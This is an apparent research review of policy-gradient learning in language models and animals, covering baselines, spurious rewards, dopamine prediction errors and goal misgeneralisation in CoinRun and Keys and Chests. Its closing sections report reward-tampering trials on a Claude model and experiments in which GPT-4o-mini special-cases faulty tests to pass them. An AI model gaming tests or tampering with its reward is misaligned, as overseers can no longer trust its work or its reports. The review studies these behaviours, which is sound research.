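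They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 also depends on how varied the answers are, because a model that always tries the same approach gains little from more attempts. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were as follows.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
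|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

On MATH, training only on wrong answers did nearly as well as PPO and GRPO at the first attempt and preserved the original model's Pass@256, while training only on correct answers lowered it by 5.7 points. The AIME figures are less precise because the exam has 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

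A model can learn what is right without ever receiving credit for a correct answer, because probabilities sum to 1 and making one answer less likely makes the others more likely. Suppose the next token can be "7" (probability 0.3) or "2" (0.2), which both lead to a correct solution, or "6" (0.5), which leads to a wrong one. The step size is 1.

| Update | How often it occurs | Change in the logit of "7" | Change in the logit of "2" | Change in the logit of "6" |
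|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit "7" | 30% | +0.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Credit "2" | 20% | −0.3 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Average when training on correct answers only | | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Penalise "6" | 50% | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Average when training on wrong answers only | | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |

The two averages are identical, and this holds generally because one version raises the probability of a correct answer, the other lowers the probability of a wrong one, and these probabilities sum to 1. Zhu and colleagues define the two objectives separately and explain their different effects by examining single updates. Crediting the correct answer "7" lowers the probability of "2", which is also correct, while penalising the wrong answer "6" raises the probability of both.

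Their experiment therefore tests the effect of the baseline, although they don't present it that way. Apart from a factor of 2 in the step size, training only on correct answers is equivalent to subtracting a baseline of −1 from the reward, and training only on wrong answers is equivalent to subtracting a baseline of +1. The language models followed the pattern Chung and colleagues had found in small problems, where policies committed early under a low baseline and kept exploring under a high one. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's output is, fell quickly with training on only correct answers and stayed close to its original level with training on only wrong ones.

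This is the best evidence from language models for the outcome claim. Plain ascent on expected reward explains why both versions became more accurate, but not why only one lost variety. Undertraining is also a poor explanation for why the other version kept its variety, since that version had the higher Pass@1 on MATH.

The contrast was starker with Qwen3-4B, which can write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Training on wrong answers brought its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, close to the 94.5 it scored with the mode on. Training on correct answers did not improve its score.

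The comparison has some weaknesses. The two versions used different numbers of answers per batch, so their effective step sizes may have differed. Clipping also limits upward and downward changes differently. Comparisons with PPO and GRPO are less direct because those runs included a small KL penalty and the two versions did not. Training only on wrong answers began to make the model worse after hundreds of updates.

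Giving correct answers a tenth of their usual weight avoided that decline. This version scored 76.6 at Pass@1 and 96.7 at Pass@256 on MATH, and 10.6 and 56.7 on AIME 2025. Multipliers of 0.1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones correspond to a baseline of about 0.82 with rewards of 1 and −1, so this version can also be read as using a high baseline.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with rewards unrelated to the answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label also raised accuracy, by 24.6 points according to a critical review by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu.

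Neither expected reward nor advantage can explain the result for random rewards. If a coin toss decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, every policy has an expected reward of 0.5, so the gradient of expected reward is zero. Every answer also has an average advantage of zero. If the model really learned something, it did so through some other part of the algorithm.

Shao and colleagues attribute the result to clipping. GRPO uses the same clipping as PPO, with limits 20% above and below a token's old probability. Yu and colleagues had pointed out that the upper limit affects rare and common tokens very differently. A token that starts at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but a token at 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach.

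With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average as long as it stays within its limits. Once the token that started at a probability of 0.9 has fallen below its lower limit of 0.72, clipping blocks further downward pushes but allows upward ones, so the token tends to recover. Clipping does not hold it down in the same way when it rises. The rare token has a limit on each side and tends to return after crossing either one. Overall, clipping favours whatever the model already does often. This effect appears only when the program makes several updates from one batch, because no probability has moved at the first update.

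Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasoned by writing Python code without running it. According to a summary of *Spurious Rewards*, the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, regardless of the quality of the reward, and accuracy rose with it. Llama and OLMo models either wrote no code or wrote code that hurt their accuracy, and spurious rewards did not help them in the same way.

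Other researchers doubted that the model had learned to reason better. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also reports that only correct rewards produced stable gains on a clean benchmark, and that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model.

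The starting score is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues found that, before any reinforcement learning, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 ranged from 0% to 69.0% depending on how they formatted the prompt. The model scored 50.6% with Qwen's own template and 69.0% with the bare question, so removing the template gained 18.4 points without any training, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak and colleagues also object that several papers measured gains from reinforcement learning against badly evaluated starting models.

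*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) applies the contamination account to the network's internals, and attributes the model's switch from reasoning to recalling memorised answers to specific layers. However, it treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so its choice of test cases already assumes that the improvement came from memory.

Contamination does not explain all the gains. *Checking the Checkers* also describes work in which researchers found gains in models outside the Qwen family and judged the clipping bias too small to provide a learning signal. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping under random rewards makes a model's output more predictable, but find that this alone does not improve accuracy. They offer a model of how spurious rewards could help even without contamination.

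*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested OLMo-2, a different family of models. Two versions of OLMo-2 trained on the same answers and random rewards, but one changed more than the other. Another test used strings of random tokens as prompts, and the results depended sharply on whether the prompts also included instructions for solving a mathematics problem. The starting model and the prompt can therefore matter a great deal when the reward carries no information.

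The cause is unsettled, and the experiment offers little support for either the update claim or the outcome claim. If clipping is responsible, writing code became more common even though its average advantage was zero, so people can't always infer a model's habits from its record of advantages.

The contamination objection also applies to the other experiments, because their main results come from Qwen models too. It is less damaging to Zhu and colleagues' comparison, because both versions started from the same model and took the same tests.

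### With and without a critic

PPO and GRPO mostly reach similar accuracy, which suggests that the choice of critic does not strongly affect which policy a language model learns. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, they were 0.3 points apart on MATH at the first attempt. The gap was larger at Pass@256 on AIME 2025, at 43.3 against 50.0, but this is a difference of only two problems.

Gao compared PPO and GRPO with A\*-PO, which estimates each prompt's value from the starting model's answers and then keeps that estimate fixed. On GSM8K, with three sizes of Qwen2.5, all the methods reached similar accuracy. PPO needed more memory and computation because of its critic, and GRPO took about twice as long as A\*-PO. A\*-PO's final policy stayed closest to the starting model, measured by KL divergence. The fixed value estimate may not be the reason, because A\*-PO also uses a different loss function.

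*Bringing Value Models Back* likewise found a marginal lead for PPO with a carefully trained critic. Methods with similar accuracy can still differ in ways that these tests don't measure. For example, Zhu and colleagues found a loss of variety that only showed up when they sampled 256 answers.

Outsiders can check such things only for models whose training methods are public. Lambert reports that early work on ChatGPT was widely known to use a variant of PPO, and that DeepSeek used GRPO for its V3 and R1 models. When Yu and colleagues first ran plain GRPO, their model scored 30, compared with the 47 DeepSeek had reported, and they concluded that DeepSeek's R1 report might have left out important details. They also complained that OpenAI's o1 announcement concealed its methods, and they released their own code and data. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* describes the Kimi k1.5 report,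 released the same day as R1, as more detailed than DeepSeek's.

A published formula may not match the code that implements it. Liu and colleagues examined several popular open-source implementations of PPO for language models and found that all of them divided the loss by the length of the answer, which PPO's stated objective does not do. Reconstructing the signal that trained a particular model therefore requires its code, group size and clipping limits as well as its reward function.

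## Does a fully expected reward still teach an animal?

A fully expected reward seems to teach an animal little new, although it helps maintain what the animal has already learned. Evidence from animals is relevant here because shard theory is based partly on how people learn from reward, and Turner designed ACTDE to resemble the reward prediction error that neuroscientists associate with dopamine.

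### Kamin's blocking experiment

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Leon Kamin's experiments on rats in the late 1960s showed that an animal can fail to connect a cue with an outcome even when the two occur close together in time. Psychologists had once assumed that this closeness was enough. Kamin first trained the rats on one cue until they had nothing more to learn about it. He then presented a second cue together with the first, followed by the same outcome. When he tested the second cue alone, the rats had learned little or nothing about it. Psychologists call this *blocking*, because knowledge of the first cue blocks learning about the second.

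Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, ran a version with sugar water. In the first stage, rats could get sugar by putting their heads into a port while a 30-second sound played. After 14 or 15 daily sessions of ten trials, the researchers added a flashing light to the sound for four days and gave sugar as before. A control group had the same training but heard a new sound in the second stage, so these rats had no reason to expect sugar when the light first appeared.

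The next day, both groups saw the light alone and got no sugar. Over three trials, the rats that had heard the same sound throughout spent less time at the port than the controls. The controls had visited the port less in the second stage, so they had probably earned less sugar while the light was flashing, yet they learned more about the light.

The Rescorla-Wagner model, published in 1972, explains blocking with a single error that all the cues share:

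$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big)$$

Here $V_i$ is how strongly cue $i$ predicts the reward, $\lambda$ is the size of the reward, and $\alpha_i$ is a learning rate that is higher for more noticeable cues. If the reward is 1 and the sound already predicts all of it, the error is zero and the light gains no predictive strength. If both cues are new and equally noticeable, each ends at 0.5.

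An expected reward still has an effect in this model. When the sound predicts 1 and the sugar arrives, the prediction stays at 1, but if the sugar doesn't arrive, the error is −1 and the prediction falls. The same is true of a policy trained with a critic, because the advantage is negative when an expected reward is missing. An advantage of zero therefore doesn't mean that the agent would behave the same way in the long run without the reward.

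Two points complicate this account of blocking. Dudhabhate and Costa note that researchers can restore learning about the second cue by changing the amount of the reward, as the model would suggest, but also by changing only its sensory properties. A rat that gets a different but equally good reward learns even though it has made no error about value. Terao and Mizunami (2017), in *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, add that competition between cues could also produce blocking, though they had found a related effect in crickets that favours prediction error over competition.

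### Dopamine as a prediction error

In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that many midbrain dopamine neurons in macaques fired in a pattern close to the TD error. The table compares the firing with the TD error for a reward of 1 with no discounting.

| Event | Reward | Value before | Value after | TD error | Firing of the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Rises |
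| Unexpected cue that predicts reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Rises |
| Fully expected reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Expected reward fails to arrive | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Falls |

Dudhabhate and Costa report that between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments behaved this way. Other researchers have since found similar signals in several species, using several recording methods.

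Recordings can't show that the signal causes learning, so Steinberg and colleagues produced the signal artificially. They used rats whose dopamine neurons responded to light from an optical fibre. The rats went through the blocking procedure, and each time sugar arrived in the second stage, the researchers stimulated the neurons with 20 brief flashes over one second. One comparison group got the same flashes but lacked the gene that made the neurons respond. Another had responsive neurons but got the flashes between trials.

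On the first test trial, the rats stimulated at the time of the sugar responded more to the light cue than either comparison group. Averaged over all three trials, the difference between groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). All groups had the same training and performed similarly in it, so the result suggests that changing the error signal can change learning even when the external reward stays the same.

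The stimulation might have acted as an extra reward instead, since rats would work to receive it. Adding 1 to the reward and adding 1 to the TD error have the same effect on that step's update, so the blocking test alone can't separate these explanations. Steinberg and colleagues checked whether stimulation made sugar more attractive by pairing the stimulation with one of two flavours the rats liked equally. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour.

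In another test, the researchers stopped giving sugar and stimulated the neurons when it would normally have arrived. The rats kept visiting the port during the cue more than the comparison groups did. The difference was still there the next day, when the rats received neither sugar nor stimulation.

TD learning also predicts that a cue can teach an animal before any reward arrives. Other researchers tested this by first teaching sixteen rats that a visual cue meant food. They then played one of two new sounds before the visual cue and gave no food. With one sound, they silenced dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds around the start of the visual cue. With the other, they silenced the neurons between trials. The rats later responded less to the sound whose trials had included the silencing. They had learned about the other sound without a reward on any of its trials, much as bootstrapping lets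 a critic's estimate reinforce an action.

When the researchers silenced the burst at the start of the visual cue during a blocking procedure with the same rats, blocking was as strong as before. If the burst had represented the prediction of food instead of an error, silencing it should have made the food surprising and prevented blocking.

### Avoiding a shock

In conditioned avoidance, an animal learns an action without getting a reward in the ordinary sense. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* describes an early version with people, in which a bell rang two seconds before an electric shock to the hand. Lifting a finger broke the circuit and prevented the shock. People first lifted the finger in response to the shock, but soon learned to lift it when they heard the bell.

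In a typical experiment on rats, a tone comes before a shock, and the rat can prevent the shock by moving to the other side of the box. *Safety out of control* describes why this puzzled early learning theorists. Nearly every moment of a rat's life is free of shocks, so it was unclear to them how the absence of one could reinforce a particular movement.

A prediction supplies the missing contrast. Let a shock have a reward of −1 and everything else 0, and suppose that earlier shocks have taught the critic to value the tone at −1. If the rat moves to the safe side, valued at 0, the TD error is

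$$\delta = 0 + 0 - (-1) = +1$$

The movement becomes more likely because the outcome was better than the critic predicted. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* applies an actor-critic model of this kind to rats. Dopamine also seems to be involved, since drugs that block it interfere with avoidance. *Safety out of control* notes that researchers used the avoidance task to screen such drugs for antipsychotic effects.

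The actor-critic model also explains why avoidance can last. In the older two-factor theory, an animal first learns to fear the tone, and relief from fear then reinforces the response that ends the tone. If so, a rat that keeps avoiding the shock should gradually stop fearing the tone and then stop responding, but in experiments animals often continue. In the actor-critic model, the critic's estimate for the tone rises towards 0 as the rat succeeds. With a learning rate of 0.2, the TD error falls from 1 on the first success to 0.41 on the fifth and 0.13 on the tenth. Once the error reaches zero, further successes neither strengthen nor weaken the response.

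Avoidance alone doesn't show that animals learn from advantage rather than reward. Plain REINFORCE can learn it too, because subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. Plain REINFORCE learns only from the shocks the rat fails to avoid, whereas the version with a baseline also learns from the shocks it avoids. Lasting avoidance is consistent with both, because avoiding the shock gives a return of 0, which leaves a plain REINFORCE policy unchanged.

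Whether safety counts as a reward also depends on where we set zero on the reward scale. Moving the zero doesn't change the advantages, which is one reason to describe avoidance in terms of a comparison.

### What does dopamine signal?

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) dispute the prediction-error account in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They propose that when something important happens, an animal looks back to find what caused it. In their account, the animal treats a cue as a cause if it comes before reward more often than expected by chance, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

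The researchers measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice, a region where many scientists expected to find a reward prediction error. In one test, mice with no experience of the task received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response grew in every mouse, whereas a prediction error should be largest for the first drops and then shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. In another test, the researchers stopped giving sugar after a cue that had predicted it. The mice stopped licking in anticipation, but the cue still triggered dopamine release long afterwards.

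*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* reports that extra rewards without a cue weakened both the dopamine response to an established cue and the licking that followed it, but extra rewards with their own cue did not. The paper argues that this conflicts with Jeong and colleagues' model and fits TD learning if the TD model also represents the time between trials. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the mice may have treated the two cues as equivalent, which would have protected the original association.

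This argument is unresolved, but it hardly affects the interpretation of blocking. Jeong and colleagues report that their model reproduces in simulation both blocking and the return of learning when the reward changes. Both sides can therefore accept that an animal learns little about a redundant cue, though they disagree about the calculation that produces this result.

A simple error rule that treats every trial alike and ignores the time between trials also can't explain the effect of spacing rewards. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) finds that how much animals learn from each reward is directly proportional to the time between rewards. Over a fixed period, more pairings of cue and reward did not increase how much they learned overall.

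In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) suggest that dopamine sets how much an animal learns from a trial, while another signal determines the direction of the change. Dopamine would then be closer to the step size in the policy-gradient formula than to the advantage. They gave thirsty mice a tone followed by sweetened water, and built a network related to REINFORCE that learned to collect the water quickly. The network learned from the gap between actual and expected performance, and a dopamine-like signal set the size of each update. The network performed significantly worse when the dopamine-like signal supplied the error instead.

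Differences between the nine mice also fitted their model. Mice with larger dopamine responses to the water in the first 100 trials ended up collecting it more slowly (r = 0.81), as did simulated mice with larger initial responses. The researchers also report that stimulating dopamine neurons had several effects that their model predicted and value learning did not. If they are right, expectations still matter for learning, but dopamine recordings are a poor way to find out what the error is.

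Dopamine neurons also don't all carry the same signal. Dudhabhate and Costa write that the pattern of a reward prediction error is clearest in neurons that project from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, and that many others show different patterns. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) describes a second kind of prediction error, in the tail of the striatum, that concerns which movement a mouse makes, regardless of the movement's value. This signal strengthens the habit of making the same movement after the same sound. On its own, it can't teach a mouse to pursue reward, but it can consolidate a habit that reward prediction errors have started.

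Some of these signals have no direct link to reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues. This may help explain why changing a reward's sensory properties can restore learning. In three experiments reported in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues. The rats learned to associate the cues with the events that followed, whether or not those events were rewarding, but the cues did not acquire value of their own.

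### From animals to policy gradients

A prediction error about a state differs from the advantage of an action. Suppose a rat expects nothing, and a drop of sugar worth 1 arrives whatever it does. The prediction error is +1, but every action has an advantage of 0 because none does better than another. If the rat's brain used this error to train a policy, it would strengthen whatever the rat happened to be doing. The effect would average out over many samples from the same policy, but a single drop could start a habit.

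Blocking is mainly evidence about how animals learn predictions, which is what the critic learns in a trained agent. It also can't show whether ACTDE or the ordinary advantage is closer to animal learning, because when an animal's actions don't affect the reward, $Q(s,a)$ equals $V(s)$ for every action, and subtracting either gives the same error. Avoidance learning could distinguish the two. If the critic values the tone at −1 but its estimate for moving to the other side starts at 0, the ordinary TD error reinforces the first successful move by +1, whereas ACTDE gives it 0 and learns only from shocks.

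Brains also differ from PPO in ways that limit the comparison. PPO learns from recorded batches, while an animal learns as it acts and has several dopamine signals in different regions. An animal can also learn about neutral cues when there is no reward to predict. It tastes a sugar reward, whereas a policy network usually doesn't receive reward as an input. A rat can therefore still learn something from a fully expected reward, such as which flavour followed which sound.

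PPO's code specifies how the advantage scales an update, so animal experiments add little evidence on that point. They could be more informative about how a history of prediction errors shapes what an animal wants, but most of these experiments measured how long rats stayed at a port or when mice licked. An animal can do either because it wants the sugar or out of habit.

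## Can an agent's values be predicted from the advantages it received?

The advantages an agent received are not enough to predict its values. An advantage sets the sign and size of an update, but the score determines which weights change, and therefore how the agent will behave in new situations. But advantages sometimes predict an agent's goal better than the reward function does, and an experiment with keys and chests is probably the best example.

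### From an action to a computation

Suppose an update makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. For a small step, the same update changes the log-probability of any other action $a'$ in any other state $s'$ by about

$$\Delta \log \pi(a' \mid s') \;\approx\; \alpha\, \hat A(s,a)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a' \mid s') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The dot product multiplies the two scores weight by weight and adds up the results. It is large if the two choices depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero if they depend on separate weights, as choices in different states do when the policy is stored as a table. The advantage scales the effect on every situation by the same factor, so it can't be used to predict where the effect will be largest. Turner makes a similar point in a footnote to his 2022 essay, using the neural tangent kernel, which is built from dot products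 of this kind.

Suppose the tidying robot trains in a bedroom with blue walls. Its policy responds to two features, a sock in view and a blue wall. Each feature affects the difference between the logits for picking up and driving past through a single weight that starts at zero. The robot picks up the sock and gets an advantage of 1. With a step size of 0.1 and both features at an activity of 1, both weights rise by 0.05. This makes the robot more likely to reach down in a white room with a sock and, by the same amount, in a blue room without one.

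If the robot's vision makes the sock feature three times as active as the wall feature, the same advantage raises the logit gap by 0.45 in the white room with a sock and by 0.05 in the empty blue room. Someone with only the record of advantages could not tell these two robots apart.

In deeper networks, backpropagation changes a hidden unit's incoming weights in proportion to the outgoing weights through which the unit affects the action, so a unit that already strongly influenced the choice tends to change more. This gives some support to the idea that training strengthens the computations behind an action, but it is only a tendency, because a unit that was merely active at the time can also gain influence.

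### Four predictions and a rival explanation

The values claim suggests at least four predictions. A fair test compares each with what we would expect from plain ascent on expected reward, which follows the exact gradient and uses no critic.

The prediction that adding a constant to every reward changes nothing is right for episodes of fixed length once the critic has adjusted, because every return and every value rise together. If the agent decides when an episode ends, the constant can change which behaviour is reinforced. Suppose the robot's episode ends when it returns to its dock. It can put away 5 objects and dock at step 50, or put away the same 5 and wander until a limit of 200 steps. Both returns are 5. With an extra reward of 1 per step, they become 55 and 205, and wandering now has the higher advantage. Treating training as ascent on expected reward leads to the same predictions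 as using advantages for both kinds of episode, because both approaches use the same returns.

The values claim also implies that behaviour which earns some reward, but less than the policy's average, will usually weaken. The exact gradient weakens such behaviour too, for instance "party" in Turner and Einhorn's example.

Rewards the agent already expects should change its policy little. In the same example, a model that follows the exact gradient for 10,000 steps collects about 99% of its reward after step 100, but about half of the final gap between its logits has opened by step 100. Total reward is therefore a very poor guide to when the preference formed. But the model used no critic, so this prediction doesn't favour advantage over the gradient of expected reward either. A difference appears only in single samples, where plain REINFORCE keeps shifting the policy at random after each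 expected reward and an accurate baseline prevents this.

The order of training should also matter, because whatever the agent learns first leaves less advantage for what it learns later. To test whether this effect requires a critic, we can follow the exact gradient with a step size of 1 for the robot with the two equally active features, giving it a reward of 1 for picking up the sock and 0 for driving past.

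| Training | Weight on sock | Weight on blue wall | Chance of reaching down in a blue room with no sock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps with a sock in a blue room | 4.1 | 4.1 | 98% |
| 1,000 steps with a sock in a white room, then 1,000 in a blue room | 7.4 | 0.6 | 63% |

By the end, both robots pick up the sock in the blue room more than 99.9% of the time, so their rewards are practically equal. They behave differently in an empty blue room because the second robot already picked up nearly every sock before it saw a blue wall. The result resembles Kamin's blocking, but it doesn't require the robot to predict reward. It is evidence against the view that the reward function alone determines an agent's habits, but ascent on expected reward fully explains it.

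To separate the values claim from this rival explanation, we would need a case where advantage and reward produce different updates on average. For example, a critic's errors might reinforce a useless detour.

### Different aims can have identical advantages

The forum user cfoster0 has pointed out that an agent trying to do the task and an agent seeking reward can earn the same reward. They can also have the same advantages. Suppose two robots take the same actions with the same probabilities in every state they meet during training, but one aims for a tidy floor and the other for a high count from the camera above the basket. Each state has the same $V$ for both robots and each action has the same $Q$, so their advantages are identical. No method could tell the robots apart using only these numbers.

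Their updates could still differ, because the two networks compute the same actions in different ways and so have different scores. Over time, training may make the networks diverge. This is one reason to build a record of an agent's history from its weight updates, as *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* suggests, rather than from its advantages.

Turner notes in an essay that if the goal is the only red object, selecting an agent for reward also selects it for reaching red objects. The match is exact only while the two aims never diverge in training. Christiano's objection to the essay relies on small differences, such as the camera counting a sock on the rim of the basket. But removing that one difference would leave many others that training never tests.

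In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) relate this to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. The same behaviour can be optimal under two reward functions, and an observer can't choose between them until the agent faces a new situation where their optimal behaviours differ.

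They also trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. In the test it went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102). This preference for colour over shape must have come from the network and how it learns, since colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well during training and every advantage the agent received was consistent with both.

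### Coins, keys and chests

The best-known experiment of this kind used CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, with $\lambda$ set to 0.95. During training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right end of the level.

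When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Here the reward function was a poor guide to what the agent would pursue.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent seeking the states the critic rated highest would have stayed there or come back. The policy kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while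 the critic had learned to give high estimates near the wall, even though the two shared most of their layers. A critic's estimates can therefore be a poor guide to a policy's goals, even when that critic was used to train the policy.

The advantages the agent received during training might predict its values better than the critic's final estimates do. If the critic's estimates rose as the agent approached the end of a level, moving right would have had a positive TD error, so the advantages would have favoured it. Once the critic expected the coin, touching it would have had a TD error near zero, like the robot's dropping the sock in the basket. But the researchers didn't report the advantages, and an agent that cared about coins would have received much the same ones in those levels.

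What the network represents may matter more. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) also trained agents in CoinRun using PPO, and their results suggest that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. If a network has no feature for coins, no advantage can strengthen its response to them in particular. However, Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin probably had some influence in their runs.

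A small change to the training levels changed the goal the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level led the agent to find coins anywhere. The reward function was the same throughout. Moving the coins changed the advantages, because the agent now missed the reward if it ran past a coin, but it changed the average gradient of expected reward in the same way.

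An agent's goal can also change without any new reward. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that trained on the usual levels, then kept learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere. It learned to go for the coin even though it received no reward information in the new levels.

Keys and Chests, a maze game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, is the most favourable case for the values claim. An agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

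Someone who read only the reward function would have expected the agent to want chests, but picking up keys probably received larger advantages than opening chests. When keys are scarce and chests are plentiful, picking up a key makes opening another chest likely, so the critic's estimate should jump at that moment. The reward for opening the chest is then already expected, so it produces little advantage.

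This reading has two weaknesses. Langosco and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that keys were a less sparse goal than chests and were correlated with reward in training. The critic may not have been necessary either, because plain REINFORCE also makes picking up a key more likely when it leads to a higher return. Keys and Chests therefore supports advantage over a literal reading of the reward function, but not over ascent on expected reward.

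### Can training without a model produce an agent that seeks reward?

Turner limited his 2022 essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, but Gwern objects that the argument fails even for these methods. A simple outer algorithm can train a network that contains a more sophisticated learning algorithm, and this inner algorithm may optimise reward.

Gwern illustrates the objection with a choice between two levers. A plain network with no input learns through REINFORCE to pull the left one. If someone then swaps the levers' rewards, the network keeps pulling the left one, and even with further training it may take a long time to change. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can receive the history of its rewards as input. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even though its weights are frozen, because it has learned to treat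 a run of failures as evidence of a swap.

Five failures is a plausible number. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. Each failure then multiplies the odds of a swap by four, so five in a row multiply them by 1,024, which raises a starting chance of about one in a thousand to about even.

The objection is a serious problem for inferring an agent's motives from its training algorithm. REINFORCE uses the same formula for the multiplier in both networks, but only the network with a memory and a record of its rewards responds to a change in reward. Gwern adds that, conversely, a planning algorithm can train a policy that merely follows habits.

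However, we cannot tell from the lever task whether such an agent is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because pulling the right lever achieves nothing except reward. A better test would show the recurrent network false values for past rewards, along with some other sign of which lever did something useful.

Turner has also moved closer to his critics on a related point, writing in his 2025 note on pretraining that RLHF "may well reinforce" a language model's existing thoughts about reward. Two models could then receive the same advantages for the same answers but develop different values, because only one had thoughts about reward when it produced them.

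In a later post, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner writes that he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. He distinguishes reward optimisation from *specification gaming*, in which a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the stated task, such as writing the tests' expected answers into its code. He reports that when Anthropic researchers tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards modifying its own reward function, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

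That is evidence against tampering by one pre-2026 model in one setting. Turner acknowledges that a model could optimise reward without tampering, and that nobody knows how to test reliably for this because different motives can produce the same behaviour. Even a model that writes about getting a higher reward might mean several things by it. One commenter thought that models like OpenAI's o3 do want to "solve the task" in some coding contexts, and that this goal is closer to reward than to what people intend.

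### Honest answers that teach a model to cheat

Experiments on language models can hold the outcomes constant and change the reasoning that led to them. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and Gillioz (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems, each with at least one incorrect test. In one problem, a function had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by treating those inputs as a special case, which Azarbal and Gillioz counted as a hack.

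They first told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it did so 28% of the time. They then kept only answers without hacks, using another model as a judge and checking by hand, which left 146 examples. They ran the training once with the instruction in the prompt and once without it, so that in the second case the model learned to produce the same answers to a neutral request.

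Training with the instruction in place lowered the rate of hacks on new problems of the same kind. Training without it raised the rate significantly above the original model's, even though every answer in the data was honest. Half of the examples contained reasoning about the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the reasoning included a possible workaround for the incorrect test, but the model then wrote the correct function.

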